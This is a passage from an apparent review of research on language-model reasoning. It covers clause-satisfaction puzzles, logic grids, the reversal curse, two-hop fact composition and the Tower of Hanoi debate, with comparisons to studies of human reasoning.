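Some of these failures have little to do with logic. Across the whole experiment, Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its limit of 16,384 tokens in 30.5% of its answers, and those answers counted as wrong. Llama-3.3-70B classified 88.3% of the unsolvable problems as solvable, so it scored badly even on problems with five clauses.

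By contrast, gpt-oss-120b never reached its token limit. If its mistakes were independent and equally likely at every clause, its 93.3% at 20 clauses would imply about 71% at 100, but it scored 40.0%. The same calculation for Qwen3-Next-80B gives about 85%, closer to its actual 76.7%. With only ten problems of each size, these estimates are rough, but they suggest that gpt-oss-120b makes more mistakes on long loops than a constant error rate would produce.

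For the solvable problems, a model could score well just by answering yes, so Es-sebbani and colleagues also asked for a solution. In one type of problem, a single clause links two groups of clauses. Each clause in the first group requires at least one of two people to be Red, and each clause in the second requires at least one of two other people to be Blue. One solution is to make everyone in the first group Red and everyone in the second Blue, except for the person in the linking clause, who is Red. With 200 clauses, gpt-oss-120b correctly said that a solution existed 73.3% of the time, but gave a valid one only 23.3% of the time. No other model gave valid solutions more often.

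The researchers then changed the problems in ways that left the logic intact. Shuffling the clauses significantly affected accuracy on all four problem types they tested. It lowered accuracy on most of them but raised it on a type in which many statements are equivalent to one another. The researchers suggest that when related clauses were grouped together, models sometimes committed too early to a wrong idea of the structure.

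They also took problems with 50 clauses and added a copy of every clause with new names. Someone who noticed this could solve the first half and reuse the solution for the second. The doubled problems were about as hard for the models as problems with 100 different clauses, and the models' working rarely showed any sign that they had detected the copy. This is more a missed opportunity than a mistake, because detecting the copy requires matching up the names, and working through all 100 clauses correctly still gives the right answer.

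Switching between fixed sentence patterns made little difference, whether the problem was about teams or locked doors. Presenting each clause as a short passage in a detective, spy or heist story lowered accuracy by about 25 points. A language model wrote the passages and checked that they preserved the clauses, so a few errors may remain. The size of the drop suggests that much of the difficulty lay in extracting the rules from the stories.

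These scores show that a long chain of thought does not by itself give a model a method unaffected by the order of the clauses. None of the leading commercial models took part, so the best models of 2026 might do differently.

### Logic grids

*Faith and Fate* also used logic grids, which combine many rules in one puzzle. A typical puzzle describes a row of houses whose owners have different pets, drinks and jobs, and gives clues such as "the doctor lives next to the person with the cat". Three houses with three attributes allow 6³ = 216 arrangements. Five houses with five attributes allow 120⁵, or about 25 billion, so solvers have to rule out most of them by deduction.

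*ZebraLogic*, a 2025 paper by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, tested models on 1,000 logic grid puzzles of increasing size. OpenAI's o1 solved nearly all the small ones but fewer than half of the largest. Scores then rose quickly. In July 2025, Alibaba reported that a new version of its own Qwen3-235B model scored 95% on the same benchmark. That figure covers puzzles of all sizes, so it could hide a lower score on the largest.

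*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates new puzzles for each test, so models cannot have memorised them. Its ten hardest tasks include logic grids, sudoku and satisfiability problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.2% on these tasks. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by 16.8% for GPT-5 and by 44.0% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. These figures pool many tasks, so they are weak evidence about logic grids in particular, but the declines suggest that software helped the models considerably.

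### Deduction in the head and on paper

People can keep very little in mind while they reason. In 2005, Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which several variables affected one another. Accuracy fell sharply between three variables and four, and was no better than chance with five. The result suggests how much people can consider at once, although the task was not a chain of deductions.

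Forward chaining is easier on paper, where a person can keep a list of facts and only has to check one rule at a time. Without paper, she must remember the facts while she searches for the next rule. Seeing the premises helps even with short arguments. Kenneth Gilhooly and colleagues reported in 1993 that people made more mistakes with syllogisms when they heard the premises than when they could see them.

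The order of the premises affects people as well as models. In 1982, Kate Ehrlich and Philip Johnson-Laird gave people three sentences about where four objects stood and asked them to draw the layout. People made more mistakes when two consecutive sentences had no object in common. They had to remember two unconnected pieces until a later sentence joined them. A model can look back at any part of the text instead of having to remember it, so its sensitivity to order probably has a different cause.

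Nobody seems to have given people the long problems from the 2026 experiment, with or without paper to write on, but researchers have tested people on shorter chains. In 1983, Lance Rips gave people without training in logic a set of valid arguments that took several steps to prove, and they accepted only about half. In FOLIO, a test that Simeng Han and colleagues designed for language models, test takers judge whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given a short list of premises. Experts got about 96% right and other participants about 62%, so the human score on such problems depends greatly on who takes the test.

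## Conclusions from facts learned in training

The puzzles about daxes and teams stated every premise in the prompt. In ordinary use, a model often has to draw conclusions from facts it learned in training and holds only in its weights. For example, a model that has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space should be able to say who the first woman in space was. If it also knows where Tereshkova was born, it should be able to say where the first woman in space was born. Language models have had trouble with both kinds of question, though neither takes much logic.

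### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name came before the description in 30 of the facts and after it in another 30, which were about other people. The researchers phrased each of these facts in 30 ways without changing its order. They included 30 more facts in both orders, to show the model that such statements can be reversed. The table gives the results for the largest version of GPT-3.

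| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model had not learned even a weak link from description to name. After training only on sentences that put the name first, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one when prompted with the description. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and training on more facts did not help.

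GPT-3 could make the inference when the prompt contained the statement. With three worked examples also in the prompt, versions of four sizes reversed about 97% to 100% of the facts. Smaller and older models are less reliable at this. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), GPT-2 tended to give a wrong name a higher probability than the right one when reversing a statement about a father and his son.

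Reversing a statement is not always valid. "Daphne Barrington is a director" does not mean that any given director is Daphne Barrington. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that careless tests may reward models for such mistakes. Berglund and colleagues avoided the problem by using descriptions that each fit only one person.

"The Reversal Curse" tested GPT-4 on the parents of 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 child-parent pairs. When given the parent's name from each pair and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The gap is larger than the two percentages suggest, because the second set of questions included only pairs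 that GPT-4 had already got right.

This result is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, since the researchers did not know what GPT-4 was trained on. Its developers may also have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. But the first Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming parents than children.

### Why recall works in one direction

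A model learns "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" by predicting each token from the ones before it, which makes the film's title more probable after the director's name. Answering the reverse question, who directed the film, requires the name to be probable after the title, and training on this sentence does not reward that.

In a very simple model, a single score w_AB could determine how likely B is to follow A:

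P(B after A) = exp(w_AB) / Σ exp(w_Ax)

where the sum covers every possible answer x. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers and all scores start at 0, so each answer has a probability of 0.1%. If training on "A is B" raises w_AB to 10, the probability of B after A becomes about 96%. The probability of A after B depends on a different score, w_BA. That score is still 0, so the probability is still 0.1%.

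*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proved that training produces this kind of asymmetry in two simplified models, and found it in experiments with multi-layer transformers. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested whether models might instead misunderstand inverse relations, such as "parent of" and "child of", and found that they did not, because accuracy was nearly the same in both directions when the training data contained both orders.

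### Training in both directions

One remedy is therefore to train models on facts in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with its word order reversed, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversal questions than models trained only on ordinary text with the same amount of computation.

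Another method hides some words in a sentence and has the model fill them in, so it sometimes has to predict the name from the description. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried this on the invented celebrities. BERT answered 86.4% of the reverse questions correctly, and Gemma 3 4B, which used a version of the method suited to models that write left to right, answered 45.0%. When the researchers never hid the name, both scores fell to 0%.

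Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity for a fact and for its reverse. The two patterns of activity were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish the difference in activity between a fact and its reverse from the difference between a fact and certain other facts. The models therefore seem to have stored the fact and its reverse separately, rather than as one fact they could use in both directions, though the classifier could have missed a more complicated link between them.

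Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got a model with a billion parameters to answer about half of the reverse questions without training it on the reversed facts. They did this by adding statements that link a name to itself. This suggests that training a model to predict the next token doesn't inevitably lead to one-way recall, though half is still a low score for such a simple inference.

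### Retrieval or deduction

The reversal curse is much milder in newer models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to where the fact appears and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts.

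Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when the question reversed it. With a chain of thought, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. GPT-5's training text probably states many facts both ways, so these results do not show that it learns both directions from a sentence in one order. Golovneva and colleagues point out that rare facts may appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens.

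In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the link in both directions and fail only to retrieve the answer. This conclusion goes a little too far, because the options supply the names. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and Oasis is one of the options, a model can answer with only the forward link, by starting from "Oasis", recalling the Boardwalk and matching it to the question.

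A chain of thought might help in the same way, by letting a model write down possible names and check each one. Calderon and colleagues favour the view that it helps the model retrieve stored facts. In models trained to reason, a chain of thought recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored.

On either account, the trouble is mainly with retrieval. Models can reverse a statement in their prompt, so they can make the deduction. But they do not make it during training, and a later question may give them no way to retrieve the fact.

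### Two facts in one question

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" requires two facts. The performer is John Lennon, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. A model that writes out its steps can look up one fact and then the other, but a model that answers immediately has to find Lennon and use him to find Ono in the same forward pass. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity.

A model that correctly names Yoko Ono as the wife of the singer of "Imagine" may not have combined two facts, because the song and Ono often appear in the same texts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. The best models still combined the facts about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer (John Lennon in the example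 above) was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, had more control because they invented the facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the pairs, the training also included questions that required both facts, with their answers, so the models could learn to combine facts. They then tested the models on the other 243 pairs, asking, for example, in which city Russ's spouse was born.

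All four models recalled the separate facts and did well on the two-fact questions when they wrote out their steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. But Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts had been in the same training document or were both in the prompt.

Transformers sometimes fail to draw a conclusion even when the necessary facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models a few short sentences stating three people's birth years and saying that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked for the birth year of one of the others, transformers with 8 billion parameters were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. These models had only basic training on text,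 without the later stages used for commercial models.

Balesni and colleagues got their most surprising result by mixing invented and real facts. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model answered about 20% of such questions correctly without written steps. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have answered about 64% correctly if it had combined them perfectly. No text could have linked the invented people to the answers, so the model must sometimes have combined two facts in a single pass.

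Lindsey and colleagues found more direct evidence inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas helped produce the answer, Austin. A shortcut from Dallas to Austin was also active.

Tests of newer models still show a gap between knowing facts and combining them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gave 20 two-fact questions to three small models, including Qwen3-1.7B. The models knew nearly all the separate facts but combined only 11 or 12 of the 20 pairs with the first wording of the questions. Their wrong answers typically gave the intermediate fact, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. On the harder questions in *Omanic* (2026), which combine several facts, a chain of thought raised one of Gemini 3 Flash's scores from 21.3% to 40.5%.

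### Where the second step fails

A model that answers "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country has identified the country but not used it to find the capital. One possible reason is that information moves through the layers in only one direction. If the model looks up Hamlet's country in layer 20 but stores Denmark's capital in layer 10, it finds the country too late to look up the capital.

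This cannot be the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the two facts needed for a conclusion would be in the right order about half the time, so models should do much better than chance. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training Llama's earlier layers on the first facts and its later layers on the second, but this did not help. They suspect that a model represents "Hay" differently when it is about to write the name than when it uses the name to look something up.

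Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial facts and some questions that required combining two of them. After long training, the model could answer a new question if the question's second fact had been the second step in a training question. Otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance, even though it had learned both facts.

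When the network answered a single-fact question, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers mostly passed it on. In a two-fact question, the upper layers had to look up the second fact, which they had learned to do only for facts that had appeared second in training. This could also explain the result with Scala, since Llama's original training text probably contained many sentences that used real facts as a second step, but none that used the invented ones.

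The same limit appears with facts in ordinary English. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered about 97% of single-fact questions correctly, but only about 1% of questions such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" The researchers then added training text that combined facts about some of the people. Accuracy rose to up to 76% on questions about those people that the models had not practised, but never exceeded 2% on questions about the other people.

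The extra text helped only if some of it, like the questions, left out the friend's name. Accuracy on questions that needed three facts stayed at about 1% or 2%. The models had therefore learned to combine facts about particular people without learning a general method.

Longer training does not reliably fix this. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built networks that run the same layers twice and pass the bridge to the second run as an ordinary token. Two of three versions answered new two-fact questions almost perfectly when they were trained to predict only the answers. When they were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then fell, even though they could still recall both facts.

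Two-fact questions are therefore harder to classify than reversals. The model can retrieve each fact on its own, but the result of the first retrieval does not reliably start the second. Writing out the intermediate step avoids this difficulty because it turns the name that links the two facts into a token, the form in which the model normally receives names.

### Directional recall in people

People also recall some things better in one direction. Most can say the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several experiments in which people had more trouble recalling lists in reverse order.

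Human memory for pairs of items is a closer comparison. In 1962, Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued that the link between two items is equally strong in both directions, and that people do worse in one direction when the item they have to produce is harder to recall. For example, someone learning Finnish may understand a word when she reads it but be unable to think of it when speaking. GPT-3 had no measurable link in the reverse direction, and Berglund and colleagues know of no effect that strong in people.

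"The Reversal Curse" did not test people on its questions about celebrities. Many film fans who have read the name of Tom Cruise's mother would probably not recognise it on its own, so GPT-4's score of 33% on naming celebrities from their parents may not be far below a human score. But someone who remembers that Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer will normally accept at once that Pfeiffer's son is Cruise. Models also make this inference when the sentence is in the prompt.

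Calderon and colleagues compare how a chain of thought helps a model to how people recall a name on the tip of the tongue. People may think of related things, or of where they learned the name, until it comes back.

People can take silent steps when they answer a question that combines two facts, as they can in mental arithmetic. Someone asked to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" will probably think of John Lennon before Yoko Ono. She is therefore more like a model that can write down one intermediate step than one that must answer in a single pass.

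## The Tower of Hanoi and long procedures

The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle published by the French mathematician Édouard Lucas in 1883, has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, arranged from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A solution can take thousands of moves, although each move is easy and one short rule produces all of them.

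The usual solution is recursive, which means that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller copies of it. To move N disks to the third peg, first move the top N − 1 disks to the second peg. Then move the largest disk to the third peg, and move the other N − 1 disks on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves for N disks, then

M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1

One disk takes one move, two disks take three, three take seven, and N disks take 2^N − 1. No shorter solution exists, because the largest disk can't move until all the others are on a single peg. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, and 20 need 1,048,575.

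A player can also solve the puzzle without recursion. On every other move, she moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction around the three pegs. In between, she makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. She never has to plan ahead, and she only needs to know where the disks are and which one she moved last.

### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. Several of the researchers had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World,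 the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The researchers mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, comparing them with versions that did not reason before answering. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but a solution did not have to be the shortest possible to count as correct.

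On the smallest puzzles, the versions without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped with medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. This happened at about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi (255 moves), but at four checkers of each colour in the checkers puzzle (24 moves) and three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves). In Blocks World, it happened at about 30 blocks.

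As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, they began to write shorter ones, although they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how much such models can increase their reasoning as problems get harder.

They then added the recursive solution to the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks as before. They found the same with Checkers Jumping, but the method supplied for that puzzle was a search that tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends. A model that followed it faithfully could need far more than 24 steps, so the Tower of Hanoi result is more informative.

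With ten disks, Claude typically made its first mistake around move 100, but with 12 disks it sometimes failed before move 50. This is odd, because the first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are exactly the ten-disk solution. To move 12 disks to the third peg, one first moves 11 to the second, which requires first moving ten to the third. So Claude made mistakes in a stretch that it could get through when the tower was smaller. Someone who followed the rule and made occasional slips would, on average, get equally far with either tower.

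### Output limits and impossible crossings

Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), within days and credited most of the writing to the model Claude Opus. He argued that the models tested had run into limits on answer length rather than reasoning. He cited an answer in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

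Each move in a list takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks. Srivastava and colleagues estimate 12 tokens per move, or about 12,000 tokens for ten disks. Lawsen's first version put the limit at six or seven disks because he assumed that the models rewrote the whole list at each step of their reasoning. Readers pointed out that they don't, and he corrected the calculation. In the revised version, he argues that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

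Shojaee and colleagues answered this in a later version of their paper. They dropped towers of more than 12 disks and pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that merely cut its answer short would produce a correct but incomplete list of moves, not an illegal move near the beginning.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the model had last reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is good evidence that the length of the answer was not the main problem. But the model still had to get all 255 moves right to solve the eight-disk puzzle, so it may have failed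 because it understood the puzzle poorly or because small errors accumulated.

Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to have trouble at four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves, but went back and forth between the same positions without finishing.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was correct. The boat in the larger puzzles held three people, which makes them unsolvable with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes and replied that most of the models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

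When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro got as many as 100 pairs across with a boat for four. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, repeating the same two moves for 99 trips out and 98 back. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, which has a much shorter solution but very few ways to reach it. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is to plan, though it measures how long a solver must go without a mistake.

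### Asking for a program

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct program and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials, but the result is easy to believe because the program is a standard exercise in programming courses.

Shojaee and colleagues see that familiarity as the weakness of the test. A model may have read the program many times, so it could write it down without understanding the puzzle. They compare the models to a student who complains about having to do an integral by hand when software can give the answer. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student can do.

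The two results are more compatible than the dispute suggests. The models could state a rule that works for any number of disks, and they did no better when the prompt included the rule. Their problem was therefore applying the rule hundreds of times without a mistake. This looks more like a failure of performance than of competence, though reciting a well-known program is weak evidence of competence.

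Another objection was that the software picks tokens partly at random, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 again with the randomness turned off, so that it always wrote the most probable token. It solved none of the eight-disk towers, compared with 18.2% when the randomness was on. Unlucky picks were not the cause, but the test doesn't rule out small errors in the model's own calculations, since the most probable token can itself be wrong.

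### How small errors could cause a collapse

Suppose a model gets each move wrong 0.1% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. By the formula used for long sums, its chance of a perfect solution falls quickly as the tower grows.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

In the Apple results, Claude's accuracy falls faster than a constant, independent error rate per move would explain. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with five disks. If it solved 95% of those towers, the same error rate per move would let it solve about 66% of eight-disk towers, but it solved almost none.

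Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli propose a different kind of accumulation in *A model of errors in transformers*. In a long repetitive task, a model's attention should pick out the few tokens that matter at each step, but they suggest that it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. These small errors add up as the text grows, and they tend to push in the same direction because the tokens resemble one another. The model still writes the correct token until the total error passes a threshold.

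With some further assumptions, they derive a formula for the accuracy a on a task of length c:

a = γ(q/2, q / (2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1) e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The two adjustable numbers are r, which measures how noisy the model's attention is, and q, which is roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. If q is 3, one can picture the total error as a random point around the centre of a sphere. The answer is right if the point lands inside the sphere, and the point tends to land farther from the centre as c increases.

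They tested this on a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. They numbered the disks in a random order instead of by size, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and gave the models an explicit method. The model writes the move number in binary, and the position of the last 1, counted from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100, with its last 1 in the third place, so it uses the third-smallest disk. The smallest, third-smallest, fifth-smallest and so on go round the pegs in one direction, and the others in the opposite direction.

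The models had to write the first c moves. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best fit was r = 0.000075 and q = 3. The table shows the accuracy these values imply. The last column shows the accuracy implied by a constant error rate, chosen to give the same accuracy at 100 moves.

| Moves | Formula | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 200 | 20% | 55% |
| 400 | 3% | 30% |

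A model that follows this formula looks almost perfect on short tasks and then seems to collapse on longer ones, though nothing changes in how it works. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that errors accumulate and that reasoning does not break down. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including reversing a list and multiplying long numbers. The formula fitted the results well in nearly every case, with the clear exception of Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition.

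A good fit is only moderate evidence for the mechanism, since a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many smooth curves. A version of the formula in which the errors do not push in the same direction fitted about equally well, and Raju and Netrapalli preferred their own partly because its values of q were easier to interpret.

They also tried to reduce the errors by labelling the tokens, which should help if models confuse similar ones. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash treat each digit in a multiplication as the coefficient of a power of x, which labelled each digit with its place. Flash then did better than Pro did with the ordinary prompt. This supports their explanation, although the new prompt also changed the method of multiplication.

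Accumulated error therefore explains the sudden drop well, as long as the chance of a slip isn't assumed to be independent at each move. It does not explain why the models wrote less as the towers grew, or why Claude sometimes failed earlier with 12 disks than with 10. Those two results may be related, because a model that has stopped working through the moves one at a time could go wrong almost anywhere.

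### Carrying out a plan

Solving the Tower of Hanoi requires finding a method and then carrying it out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studies only the second part, using a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

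Nearly all the models tested got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models completed more turns correctly, although the smaller ones could already do a single step almost perfectly.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the models' earlier answers. With a fully correct record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the models made. They call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models showed it too. Models are trained to predict text, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes may be another mistake.

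Reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors. At turn 100, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when every one was right. Their chains of thought did not refer back to the earlier answers. Deleting the record helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

Reasoning models may still be affected by their own mistakes within a single long answer. In these tests, the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, but when a model writes out 255 moves in one answer, any wrong moves stay in its context.

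Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list the models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even very large models managed no more than six words.

| Model, with reasoning | Words in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

GPT-5's result shows that a transformer can carry out a procedure with more steps than solving a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi requires. Its addition task is easier in one respect, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, whereas each position in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the one before.

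Small gains in accuracy can make a large difference here. If mistakes are independent, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

where p is its accuracy on one step. At 99%, H is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. So a gain of less than one percentage point on short tests can mean a tenfold gain on long ones.

All these models date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published comparable Tower of Hanoi results for the leading models of late 2026. Mohsenvand's sums are a rough substitute. Adding two 1,000-digit numbers takes about as many steps as moving ten disks, and GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 of 20 such sums right. A model that can do this would probably not fail at eight disks, although the puzzle also requires it to keep track of a changing arrangement of disks.

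### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues describe a system that used language models to solve a 20-disk tower, making more than a million moves without an error. Each request gives a model the current position, the last move and the rule about the smallest disk, and asks only for the next move and the resulting position. A program then passes that position to the next request.

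The program also asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. It throws out any reply that shows signs of trouble, such as the wrong format. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that the votes are independent, and that all the wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

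If p is 99%, a lead of three votes leaves about one wrong move in a million, which would give only a 34% chance of completing 20 disks. A lead of four votes divides the error rate by about 100 and raises that chance to about 99%. This calculation assumes that errors are random, because voting cannot correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time it sees a particular position.

The model applied a stated rule to one position at a time and wrote down the result. The researchers supplied the method, and the program tracked progress, compared the answers and controlled when to continue. Mohsenvand's adder divides the work similarly, but he could test all 242 inputs his model might receive. A tower of 20 disks has 3^20 possible positions, or about 3.5 billion, so Meyerson and colleagues relied on votes rather than a complete check.

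The million-step run is therefore not evidence that a model can solve 20 disks by itself. It is evidence that the models can follow the rule, since a system that did not apply it reliably to single positions could not have finished. The run also fits the work on self-conditioning, because no request contains the record of earlier moves. *LEAD* (2026) uses the same one-step arrangement for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. The model writes both the move and the new position, so researchers can distinguish a badly chosen move from a good move recorded wrongly.

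### Larger towers and disguised ones

After the Apple paper appeared, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *The Guardian* about AI systems that break down over puzzles a child can do. Many children can solve the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, which takes seven moves. Psychologists normally use three to five disks even with adults, and nobody seems to have measured how many adults can complete eight.

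Someone with a wooden tower also has an easier task than the models had, because she can always see where the disks are and can take back a bad move. A fair comparison would have people write out all 255 moves without a tower and fail them for a single illegal move, and many would probably lose their place.

People do make mistakes on smaller towers, mainly because they forget what they were trying to do. In 2001, John Anderson and Scott Douglass studied people who had learned to solve the puzzle by setting themselves goals, such as clearing the disks above a larger one. They were slower and less accurate when they had to recall an earlier goal. The recursive solution requires many such goals, and the number to remember grows with the tower. A written list would remove the need to remember them, as a chain of thought can for a model.

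Sinha and colleagues contrast self-conditioning with human practice, saying that people typically improve at a task as they repeat it. They give no data, but earlier research partly supports them. In 1979, Yuichiro Anzai and Herbert Simon described a woman who solved the five-disk puzzle several times in one session. She started with trial and error and worked out the recursive method by herself. But people can get worse at dull tasks. Norman Mackworth reported in 1948 that people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. Following a known rule a thousand times is probably closer to Mackworth's task than to learning a new puzzle.

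Changing the story can make the same puzzle much harder for people. In 1985, Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon compared the Tower of Hanoi with versions about monsters holding globes of different sizes. The monsters passed the globes to one another in some versions and made them shrink or grow in others. The rules matched those of the tower, so a solution to one version could be translated into a solution to another, yet people took about 16 times as long on the hardest version as on the easiest. Kotovsky and colleagues attributed much of the difficulty to the effort of keeping unfamiliar rules in mind. People spent most of their time learning to make moves easily, and once they could, they usually solved the puzzle quickly.

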